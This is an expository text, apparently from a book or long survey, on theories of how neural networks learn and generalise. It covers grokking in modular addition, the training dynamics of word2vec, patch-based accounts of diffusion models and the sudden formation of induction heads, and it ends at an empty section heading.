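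A network with wave-shaped weights can add any two numbers, including pairs it never saw. Its hidden units have a weight for each number, not for each pair. If it trains on 30% of the pairs for $p=113$, each number occurs about 68 times in the training set, so many other sums help set the weights used for an unseen sum. The harder question is why training on part of the addition table produces waves instead of memorised answers. Most of the evidence comes from grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

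### From memorised answers to waves

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer with a weight decay of 1, using all the training pairs in every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. To see what happened in between, they tracked two more losses, using the five frequencies of the finished network. The restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the wave method improves. The excluded loss removes them and covers only training pairs, so it is low when the network relies on memorised answers.

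| Steps | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The wave method formed thousands of steps before test accuracy improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learn other operations similar to addition. It explains that test accuracy improves late because good test performance requires both a general method and the absence of memorised answers.

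These measurements describe one kind of change but don't predict it, because both losses depend on frequencies known only after training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the change will come. They did find that their networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation, and that the delay disappeared with enough training pairs.

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained their two-layer ReLU network on 75% of the 529 pairs for $p=23$, with a weight decay of 2.0. The network adds the weights for its two inputs before applying the ReLU, so it gives the same output for 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. About three quarters of the training pairs have their mirror image in the training set too, and therefore count twice in the gradient. By step 1,000 the network had memorised these common pairs, but its accuracy on the rare pairs, which have no mirror image in the training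 set, had fallen to zero. Test accuracy also fell, from about 5% to zero. The network then learned the rare pairs and finished memorising at around step 2,200.

At that point test accuracy was about 70%, but a network can reach that without learning anything about addition. In a random split of this size, about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The network got those right and failed completely on the rest, as any network that adds its inputs first would after memorising the training set.

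By step 2,200 each unit had also begun to favour a single frequency, with noise at the others. Over the next several thousand steps the weights kept growing while the minor frequencies shrank, and the test loss dropped sharply. He and colleagues place a turning point near step 10,000, after which the training loss was almost zero, the weights shrank, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' run, by contrast, the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network has started to generalise.

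He and colleagues explain their three stages as a contest between reducing the loss and weight decay. Only part of this account is proved:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A unit that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align | proved for squaring units, small starting weights and all pairs |
| If a unit starts with several equally strong frequencies, the best-aligned one wins | proved with high probability under similar conditions |
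| Evenly spread waves give the right answer for every pair | proved for idealised weights |
| The network learns common pairs before rare ones | observed |
| Weight decay removes the minor frequencies | inferred from measurements during training |
| The network generalises from 75% of the pairs | observed |

In the three-stage account, weight decay turns a memorising network into one that generalises, but the equations behind the proofs don't include weight decay.

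### How weight decay can end the lazy phase

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that weight decay can cause a long delay followed by a sudden change. They assume gradient flow on a smooth network in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. They also assume that the output starts at zero, the starting weights are scaled up by a large factor $\alpha$, the weight decay $\lambda$ is small, and the network's tangent kernel can fit the training data.

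The large weights make training lazy at first, but weight decay shrinks them roughly as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, so they reach an ordinary size at about

$$t^*=\frac1\lambda\ln\alpha.$$

Until shortly before $t^*$, the network computes the kernel's solution. Shortly after $t^*$, its weights satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions for being the smallest weights that fit the data or, in classification, the weights with the widest margin for their size. Other weights can also satisfy these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the minimum. "Shortly" means within any fixed percentage of $t^*$, provided $\alpha$ is large enough, so the change is sudden compared with the training time before it.

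The example (1, 2) → 5 shows how the two solutions can differ. Replace the two-weight model with

$$f=(g_1^2-h_1^2)\,u+(g_2^2-h_2^2)\,v,$$

and start all four weights at a large $\alpha$. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two brackets. Raising $g_1$ by a small $\delta$ and lowering $h_1$ by the same amount changes $w_1$ by $4\alpha\delta$, so the fit that needs the least movement has the smallest $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is the familiar (1, 2), which gives 1 for the new input (1, 0). Weight decay, however, penalises $g_1^2+h_1^2$. The cheapest way to produce a given $w_1$ is to set one of the pair to zero, at a cost of $|w_1|$, so the late solution has the smallest $|w_1|+|w_2|$. That is (0, 2.5), which gives 0 for the new input.

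The model fits its example early and generalises late if the true rule is $2.5v$, but is right early and wrong late if the rule is $u+2v$. The weights (5, 0) also satisfy the KKT conditions, although this solution is unstable and gradient flow from the equal start doesn't end there.

Lyu and colleagues showed both outcomes in experiments on larger models of this kind. With 256 examples, 100,000 inputs and a rule that used only three of those inputs, the model grokked. With a rule that suited the early solution, test accuracy reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%. They call this drop misgrokking. Whether the late solution is better therefore depends on the data.

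They also trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The kernel's solution fills every unseen entry with zero. The training loss reached its minimum after about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after roughly a million. For their settings ($\alpha=10$, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, learning rate 0.1), the formula for $t^*$ gives about 230,000 steps, which is a fair prediction given that the theorem is exact only in the limit of large $\alpha$.

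Lyu and colleagues studied modular addition only in experiments. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the pairs for $p=97$ reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps and needed about ten times as long to generalise. Larger starting weights or less weight decay lengthened the delay, as the formula predicts. But the theorem doesn't cover ReLU units, which are not smooth, and it doesn't show that the network with the smallest weights would add unseen pairs correctly.

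### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking does not require weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without it, and the network grokked while its weights grew. In their view, a network groks when it first fits the data with nearly fixed features and learns better features later, whatever causes the switch.

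They analysed a simpler task, in which the correct output is half the square of one weighted sum of $D$ inputs. Each hidden unit applies the function $h+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$ to its own weighted sum $h$, the output weights are fixed, and a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the network's output. A lazy network needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples, because its starting kernel gives quadratic functions small eigenvalues. A network that learns which direction matters needs closer to $D$ examples. With 100 inputs and $\epsilon=0.25$, the lazy network needs about 20,000 examples and the network that learns the direction needs perhaps a few hundred.

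Kumar and colleagues predict grokking when the number of training examples lies between these two numbers, if the network starts lazy and its starting features suit the task badly. With fewer examples the network never generalises, and with many more the test loss falls along with the training loss. In their experiments, raising the factor $\alpha$, which makes the network lazier, lengthened the delay. Lowering it eliminated grokking in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The two sample sizes come from earlier results about kernels and about networks that see fresh examples at every step, so they give the range in which grokking is possible but not how long it takes.

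Others have found that weight decay matters a great deal. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on 80% of the pairs and gave a tenth of the training set random labels.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all training pairs, including the wrong labels, and gets no test pairs right |
| 0.0001 | fits all training pairs and gets almost all test pairs right |
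| 0.0005 | generalises well and ignores the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | training fails to converge |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues report that their network also generalised without weight decay, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow drift, triggered or sped up by weight decay, towards the rich one. A run without weight decay might therefore fail to generalise only because it ended too soon, though not every such run would necessarily succeed with more time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation is still unclear.

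In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking differently, as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Weight decay favours the circuit that achieves the same scores with smaller weights. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, while a general method needs about the same weight for any number of pairs, so weight decay favours the generalising circuit only above some training set size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the account predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised loses the ability after further training on too few examples. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network generalises late and only partly. These results are good evidence for the competition where weight decay is present, but Kumar and colleagues' runs without it need another explanation.

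The move from lazy to rich training doesn't fit every run either. In He and colleagues' network, the units started to favour single frequencies before memorisation ended, so the features were already changing while the network memorised. The size of the starting weights may account for such differences. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) multiplied the starting weights by a factor and kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. As the factor increased, steady learning changed smoothly into grokking, and for modular addition the change came at a factor of about 0.4. The delay in grokking therefore depends on the set-up, and an explanation of why networks generalise on this task must also cover runs without a delay.

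### How many pairs are enough?

None of these accounts determines how much of the addition table a network needs. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues address this question in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) for two-layer networks with squaring units. They prove that a kernel that treats all the numbers alike needs a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large $p$ is. Random starting weights don't systematically distinguish 5 from 17, so the theorem covers the lazy phase of many architectures.

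The sum rule for learnabilities gives a short version of the argument. Take the yes-or-no question of whether the answer is 14. The correct response is yes exactly once in every row and column of the addition table. Subtracting the average, $1/p$, makes the correct responses add up to zero along each row and column. There are $(p-1)^2$ independent functions with this property, and the kernel can't favour any of them over the others, so they all have the same learnability. The learnabilities add up to at most $n$, so each is at most $n/(p-1)^2$. With 30% of the pairs for $p=113$, this limit is about 0.31, so the squared error over the whole table is at least 48% of the error from always guessing 1/113. For a larger $p$, the same share of the table gives almost the same limit.

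Mohamadi and colleagues then prove that a network can do much better if it fits its training data and its largest weight stays below a fixed limit. When the network has to choose one of $p$ answers, about $p^{5/3}$ training pairs are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about $p^{-1/3}$ of all pairs, or 21% for $p=113$ and 10% for $p=1009$. In an easier version, the network receives three numbers and must indicate whether the third is the sum of the other two. About $p^2$ of the $p^3$ possible triples are then enough, which is less than 1% for $p=113$.

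The proofs use classical learning theory, which applies because networks with capped weights can't fit arbitrary labels on that many examples, unlike the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The cap is relevant to practice because other researchers have found that Adam, a common optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, implicitly limits the largest weight.

But the theorem assumes that the trained network satisfies the cap. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such networks exist, and show by experiment that gradient descent finds them when the loss includes a small penalty on the largest weight. Their measurements also support the claim that the network leaves the lazy phase. The tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. When they made the starting weights small enough, the gap between training and test accuracy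 disappeared, although both improved more slowly. The bounds don't depend on the network using waves, so the same guarantee would apply to a network with some other solution and equally small weights.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) connects the amount of data to the features that a two-layer network learns. It divides training into three stages. In the first, the lazy stage, the output layer fits the training data using random hidden features. In the second, the structure of the error signal sent back to the hidden layer lets each hidden unit learn independently, by climbing an energy function whose local maxima are exactly the features that emerge. In the third, the units interact, and the signal shifts towards features that are still missing.

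The training pairs shape the energy function, so how much data is enough depends on its maxima. A network can generalise if the maxima corresponding to general features remain when part of the table is missing. Tian uses this framework to derive scaling laws for memorisation and generalisation, along with the roles of weight decay and the learning rate. This is closer to a joined explanation than the bounds on the largest weight, because the energy function determines both which features form and how much data they need.

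### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking on modular arithmetic in kernel machines, which have no hidden units. Their method fits a kernel machine to the training data, measures how strongly its output reacts to changes in each input and each pair of inputs, and averages the results over the training examples. This gives a matrix, the average gradient outer product, which reweights the inputs for the next round's kernel machine. The features improve from round to round without backpropagation, the procedure that passes error signals back through a network's layers.

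This is consistent with the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose definition of a kernel method excludes kernels chosen using the training data. It also supports the idea, shared by most of these theories, that a learner with fixed features fails on this task but one that adapts its features can succeed.

Grokking in kernel machines counts against any claim that grokking requires something specific to networks. Kernel machines have no competition between frequencies within a hidden unit, no effect of Adam on the largest weight and no large starting weights that slowly shrink, so none of these can be the cause there. They may still be the cause in networks, since two learners can reach the same answers by different routes. A theory of how a network came to generalise has to describe the network's own route, but one that attributes generalisation to the task and to feature learning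 in general should also cover kernel machines.

### What a full derivation would need

A full derivation would start from random weights and part of the addition table, and show that training produces waves clean enough for the network to add pairs it never saw. Two routes look possible, but both have gaps.

One approach extends He and colleagues' equations for the waves to incomplete data. Wang and colleagues start by comparing the early gradient on a random sample of pairs with the gradient on the whole table. The two agree on average, apart from an overall factor that depends on how many labels are wrong, and their theorem bounds how widely the sampled gradient scatters. When the weights are random and the units have no linear part near zero, as with squaring units, this bound is about as large as the signal, meaning the part of the gradient that makes the waves grow. Once a unit's weights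 have formed a wave, the signal is about $\sqrt p$ times as large, so the sample matters much less.

Missing pairs could therefore change which frequency a unit learns, but this doesn't harm generalisation, because the task doesn't favour any frequency. The GELU units in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which are smooth versions of the ReLU, are a harder case. They do have a linear part, so for small weights the allowed scatter is much larger than the signal.

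The bigger obstacle comes later in training. The equations treat each hidden unit separately, which is accurate only while the weights are small and the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. Once the network has memorised its training pairs, it answers them confidently and the units affect one another. A proof would have to follow the weights through this stage, with weight decay included, and show that the minor frequencies disappear and the phases end up spread evenly enough for the noise to cancel. It might be easier to first consider small initial weights, for which experiments show little or no delay, and prove that the waves form before the network can memorise.

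On the other route, the waves would be explained last. Lyu and colleagues prove that training from large starting weights leads to a candidate for the smallest weights that fit the data, and their smoothness condition allows squaring units. The next step would be to show that this solution generalises. Mohamadi and colleagues prove something similar, but for a cap on the largest weight, whereas weight decay limits the sum of the squares, which can be small even if a few weights are large. Theorists have also shown that networks with the widest margin use waves, but that result covers the full table and uses a third measure of weight size. Joining these results would require a single measure that training provably keeps small. Keeping it small would also have to guarantee correct answers on unseen pairs and lead to waves when part of the table is missing.

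## Has the chain been completed for word vectors or image generators?

Researchers who study modular addition or Boolean formulas know the correct rule because they chose it. Nobody can write down the rule behind ordinary text or photographs, so a theory for such data has to start from measured statistics. One theory of word vectors solves the training process and predicts the features. A theory of image generators predicts individual images but does not cover training.

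### Word vectors from word counts

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gives each word $i$ a vector $w_i$, a list of a few hundred numbers. Training raises the inner product $z=w_i\cdot w_j$ for words that occur near each other in a text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. After training, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", although the loss doesn't include analogies.

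If $z$ is the inner product of two words' vectors, a pair from the text adds $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ to the loss, and a random pair adds $\ln(1+e^{z})$. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the vectors could have as many entries as needed, training would make each inner product equal to the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$. Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. But with 10,000 words and vectors of 200 entries, the table of inner products has rank at most 200, so it can only approximate the PMI table. Their result doesn't determine which approximation training finds.

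Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a simplified loss. For small weights,

$$\ln(1+e^{-z})\approx\ln2-\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{8}.$$

At $z=1$ the approximation gives 0.318 and the true value is 0.313. At $z=3$ it still gives 0.318, but the true value is 0.049.

They also use the same vectors for both words in a pair, whereas word2vec has two sets, and they divide each pair's contribution by $P_{ij}+P_iP_j$. This reduces the influence of very common words such as "the", much as word2vec does by skipping many of their occurrences. Completing the square then turns the loss, apart from constants, into

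$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j-M_{ij}\big)^2,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{2\,(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}.$$

Training now amounts to matrix factorisation, which means approximating the table $M$ by inner products of short vectors. Each entry of $M$ measures how far a word pair's co-occurrence departs from chance. If two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}=1$ and the PMI is 1.10. If they never occur together, $M_{ij}=-2$, but the PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to the PMI table therefore uses most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur together.

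The best vectors of length $d$ come from the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Suppose a text contains four equally common words, "army", "navy", "violin" and "piano". Words on the same subject (including a word with itself) occur together 1.5 times as often as chance, and words on different subjects occur together half as often as chance. Then $M$ is 0.4 within a subject and −0.67 across subjects. Its only positive eigenvalue is 2.13, and the eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1). For $d = 1$, the learned vector is therefore 0.73 for "army" and "navy" and −0.73 for "violin" and "piano", up to an overall sign. This feature separates war from music, and it can be calculated from the word counts alone.

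As in a deep linear network, training learns the strong modes first. Along eigenvector $k$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the variance of the word vectors rises from its small starting value $s_k^2$ to $\lambda_k$ over a time of about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}.$$

The exact solution again assumes an aligned start. Karkada and colleagues argue that training from small random weights follows the same path, apart from a rotation, as the initial weights shrink to zero. They drop some terms and give reasons why these stay small, but they have not proved a bound on them. Unlike the solutions of Saxe and colleagues, this solution doesn't need whitened inputs.

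### How close is the solved model to word2vec?

Karkada and colleagues trained both models on two billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. They also factorised $M$ directly, which requires only the word counts and takes about ten minutes on one graphics card. The analogy test consists of questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The other two tests compare how the models and people rank word pairs by similarity, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

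| Method | Analogies correct | Similarity, MEN test | Similarity, WordSim353 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Solved model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of $M$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorisation of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The solved model comes within three percentage points of word2vec on analogies. The similarity tests hardly distinguish the top four methods, so the analogies provide most of the evidence that $M$ is the right table. The learned directions also match. In both models, the first three correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. The directions no longer have an obvious meaning by the hundredth. The learning times agreed with the formula even though the experiments used random batches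 and larger starting weights than the theory assumes.

An analogy works when the differences between related words, such as "went" minus "going" and "ate" minus "eating", point in nearly the same direction. Karkada and colleagues found that these differences behave like a shared signal plus random noise, with most of the signal in a few of the strongest eigenvectors. As the model learns more directions, it first picks up more signal and later mostly noise. The highest signal-to-noise ratio roughly predicts how many analogies of a given type the model completes.

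The theory therefore derives both the features and the training path, apart from the missing bound, from the word counts. It predicts what happens if someone changes the text, the length of the vectors or the stopping time. It is weakest on generalisation, because it predicts the vectors, which the researchers then score on the analogies, but no formula derives the 66% from the word counts. The test also differs from those in earlier sections, because a word that never occurred in training has no vector, so the model can generalise only by using familiar words in a task it wasn't trained on.

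The approach depends on how the word pairs are weighted. For arbitrary weights, finding the best factorisation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and Karkada and colleagues can't say what training finds. Word2vec's usual settings only approximately satisfy their condition on the weights. The model is also linear in each word's vector, so we can learn little from it about networks whose features depend on combinations of inputs.

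### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

Image generators are nonlinear. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the computer mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

and the network has to recover $x_0$ from $x$. The number $\alpha$ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). To generate a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the network's estimate at each step. The estimate is equivalent to the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

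The training loss has an exact minimum. The best estimate is an average of all the training images $x_i$, with weights

$$p_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

which are the probabilities that $x$ came from each image. Suppose the images have a single pixel and there are two training images, −1 (black) and 1 (white). If we ignore the factor $\sqrt\alpha$ and call the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy value of 0.2, it is 0.20 when $\sigma=1$ and 0.98 when $\sigma=0.3$. As the noise falls, the estimate moves to the nearest training image, which pulls $x$ closer to that image and makes the next estimate more extreme.

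A diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly would only reproduce training images, so a theory has to explain why trained models miss the minimum in a way that lets them produce useful new ones. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, networks could fit the training data perfectly and still generalise.

### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of input pixels around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation symmetry, or equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli calculate the best possible estimate among all functions with these properties, without simulating a network.

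- With translation symmetry alone, the formula is the same as before, but the training set now includes every shifted copy of every image. The model can generate only shifted training images.
- With locality alone, each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches the patches at the same position in the training images. Distant parts of the picture can then come from different images.
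- With both, the formula compares each patch with training patches from every position, so an ear from one corner of a photograph can appear in another.

Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which reveal where the edges are. Kamb and Ganguli account for this by comparing edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the edge.

They prove that, if the process settles down, every pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Suppose there are only two training images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are three pixels wide. Each pixel must then have the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. On a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join, any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition. There are about 4.9 million such patterns, and many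 more that are not stripes, whereas the perfect denoiser would produce only the two training images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave trained networks and their formulas the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They used a ResNet and a U-Net, both without attention. Each output pixel of the ResNet can depend on at most a 17-by-17 patch. The U-Net processes the image at several scales, so its output pixels can depend on the whole image. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 means the prediction accounts for all the variation between pixels.

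| Training images | ResNet, patch theory | ResNet, perfect denoiser | U-Net, patch theory | U-Net, perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These results are for networks that removed the noise in 150 steps. With 20 steps, the match on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.90 for the ResNet and 0.82 for the U-Net, and Kamb and Ganguli have no theoretical explanation for the difference. The U-Net's score on faces comes from the formula with locality alone. Adding translation symmetry lowers it to 0.85, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs and the U-Net can use position.

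The theory also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generate trousers with three legs, and the formula produces the same extra leg from the same noise. Late in generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so nothing constrains the number of legs across the whole picture.

For a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the theory's match on CIFAR-10 drops to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network often seems to turn the predicted patchwork into a recognisable object, and the theory doesn't explain how.

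Judged by the six tests, the account does well to predict individual outputs on unseen noise, which few theories attempt. But it takes one quantity, the patch size, from the trained network. The patches shrink as the noise falls, and at each noise level Kamb and Ganguli choose the size whose predictions best match the network's estimates. They cannot predict it in advance.

The explanation also leaves out the hidden features, because the formula describes only the network's outputs. CIFAR-10 contains about 51 million patches of any given size, while the ResNet has roughly 3.5 million weights. The network can't be storing all the patches, so it must approximate the formula in some other way.

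### Does locality come from the architecture or the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the patches reflect correlations between pixels in the training images. They start from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the noisy image into the principal components of the training data and multiplies a component of variance $\lambda^2$ by

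$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Components that vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weak components almost vanish. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise variance is 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the noise variance is 0.01, these weights become 0.95 and 0.04. In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so even without convolution the filter relies on a patch around each pixel that shrinks as the noise falls.

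Lukoianov and colleagues tested this in two ways, each time measuring how strongly an output pixel reacts to each input pixel. They first kept the data fixed and changed the architecture. A U-Net and a transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10, reacted to similar patches, which resembled those of the Wiener filter. The transformer's architecture doesn't force it to be local, because attention can connect any two parts of an image.

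Then they kept the U-Net and changed the data. They added a large letter W to every CIFAR-10 image in a random colour, sometimes so faint that it was hard to see. The average image stayed the same, but the pixels along the W now varied together. When they trained the U-Net from scratch on these images, its output depended on a W-shaped set of pixels that stretched across the image, even at low noise. This pattern would not have appeared if convolution made the U-Net local.

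This second experiment is convincing for networks that can use the whole image. It can't show that architecture never matters, because a ResNet limited to 17-by-17 patches could not learn a W that extends further, whatever the data. Kamb and Ganguli's results for faces fit this reading. The U-Net used the position of each pixel and drew more structured faces than the ResNet, although both learned from the same photographs. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but say its main role is to capture the locality in the data.

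Both accounts recombine patches, and the dispute is over where the patches come from. Lukoianov and colleagues keep Kamb and Ganguli's formula but compute the patches from the Wiener filter, dropping pixels whose weight is below 2% of the largest. Each pixel gets its own patch, which can have any shape. They leave out translation symmetry because it didn't improve the match. The next table compares the predictions with images from a U-Net, again using $r^2$.

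| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula with patches from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with other random weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.30 on CIFAR-10 in this table and 0.90 for the U-Net in their own test. The two papers used different networks and numbers of steps, and one reports means and the other medians, so scores can only be compared within a table. In this table, a linear filter beats the original patch formula on all three datasets, and patches from the data do better still. But two U-Nets that differ only in their random starting weights agree far more closely with each other than with any formula, especially on the digits. Some regular behaviour of the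 trained network is therefore still unexplained.

Computing the patches from the data means they don't have to be measured on a trained network, which brings the theory closer to passing the first test. The second link is still missing, because Lukoianov and colleagues show that trained networks resemble the Wiener filter but don't derive this resemblance from gradient descent.

### Two training times

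Neither patch theory explains why training stops short of the perfect denoiser. The U-Net's architecture lets every output pixel depend on the whole image, so locality doesn't prevent it from copying training images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) distinguishes the training time at which the network starts to generate good new images from the time at which it starts to reproduce its training images. The first stays about the same as the training set grows, while the second increases in proportion to the number of images. With enough images, training therefore ends long before memorisation begins.

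Such a gap can arise with the fixed kernel with values 1 and 0.8, which removed the error shared by two inputs faster than the difference between their errors. With $n$ training examples, the error that all examples share decays at a rate of $0.8+0.2/n$, and errors that differ between examples decay at a rate of $0.2/n$. The shared error takes about 1.25 units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$, however many examples there are. The errors that differ take $5n$ units, which is 500 for 100 examples and 50,000 for 10,000. Memorising is slower because the network has to fit what is specific to each example, and each example contributes only $1/n$ of the gradient.

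This gives the image case some of the dynamics it lacked, but the two theories have not yet been joined. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the two times for a simplified network whose hidden features are random and fixed, and observe them in U-Nets. Their analysis covers when copying begins, but not which patches the network uses before then. To join the theories, one would have to follow a convolutional network from its random initial weights and show that it reaches something close to the patch formula between the two times.

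## Can language models be explained this way?

A language model is a transformer that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Nobody has derived the behaviour of a whole language model from its architecture and training data. Researchers best understand the origin of one part, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

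If a story mentions Ottoline Kreb once and the name Ottoline reappears a page later, a model with an induction head predicts Kreb, even if the name never occurred in its training data. The circuit needs two attention heads, the components through which each token collects information from earlier tokens. A head in the first layer attaches to every token a record of the token before it, so Kreb carries the record "Ottoline". When Ottoline reappears, a head in the second layer searches the records for a match, finds Kreb and copies it into the prediction.

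*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights. The heads form during a short period of training, and in-context learning improves sharply during the same period.

### Why the head forms suddenly

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied the sudden change in a small network with two attention layers and a classifier on top. The network received eight pairs of an item and a label, then a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight, and had to choose its label from 32 possibilities. It could either memorise the label of each class or read the answer from the context. Having many classes, or several items of the same class in one sequence, favoured reading from the context.

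When some of the training sequences used entirely new classes, accuracy rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network had only learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The two attention heads formed when accuracy jumped.

Reddy reproduced this behaviour with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. The number $a$ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, $b$ how strongly the second layer looks for a match, and $c$ how strongly the classifier responds to the labels it receives. With $N$ pairs in the context and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

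$$\ln\!\big(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z=\frac{c\,(e^y-1)}{e^y+2N},\qquad z'=\frac{c\,e^y}{e^y+2N},\qquad y=\frac{b\,e^a}{e^a+N}.$$

All three numbers start at zero. At that point only a change in $c$ reduces the loss, by helping the network rule out the $M-N$ labels that are not in the context. The gradient for $b$ is zero until $c$ has grown, and the gradient for $a$ is zero until $b$ has grown, so the loss falls slowly at first. Once $c$ is large, small changes in $a$ and $b$ reduce the loss a lot, so it drops suddenly.

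The formula also predicts that learning fails when the context contains every possible label, so that $M=N$, because there is then nothing to rule out and the first step has no gradient. In a simplified network trained this way, only two of six runs learned to read the answer from the context, and the full network was unreliable too. This is good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't give a formation time, and Reddy designed the formula after inspecting trained networks.

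### Reducing a transformer to three numbers

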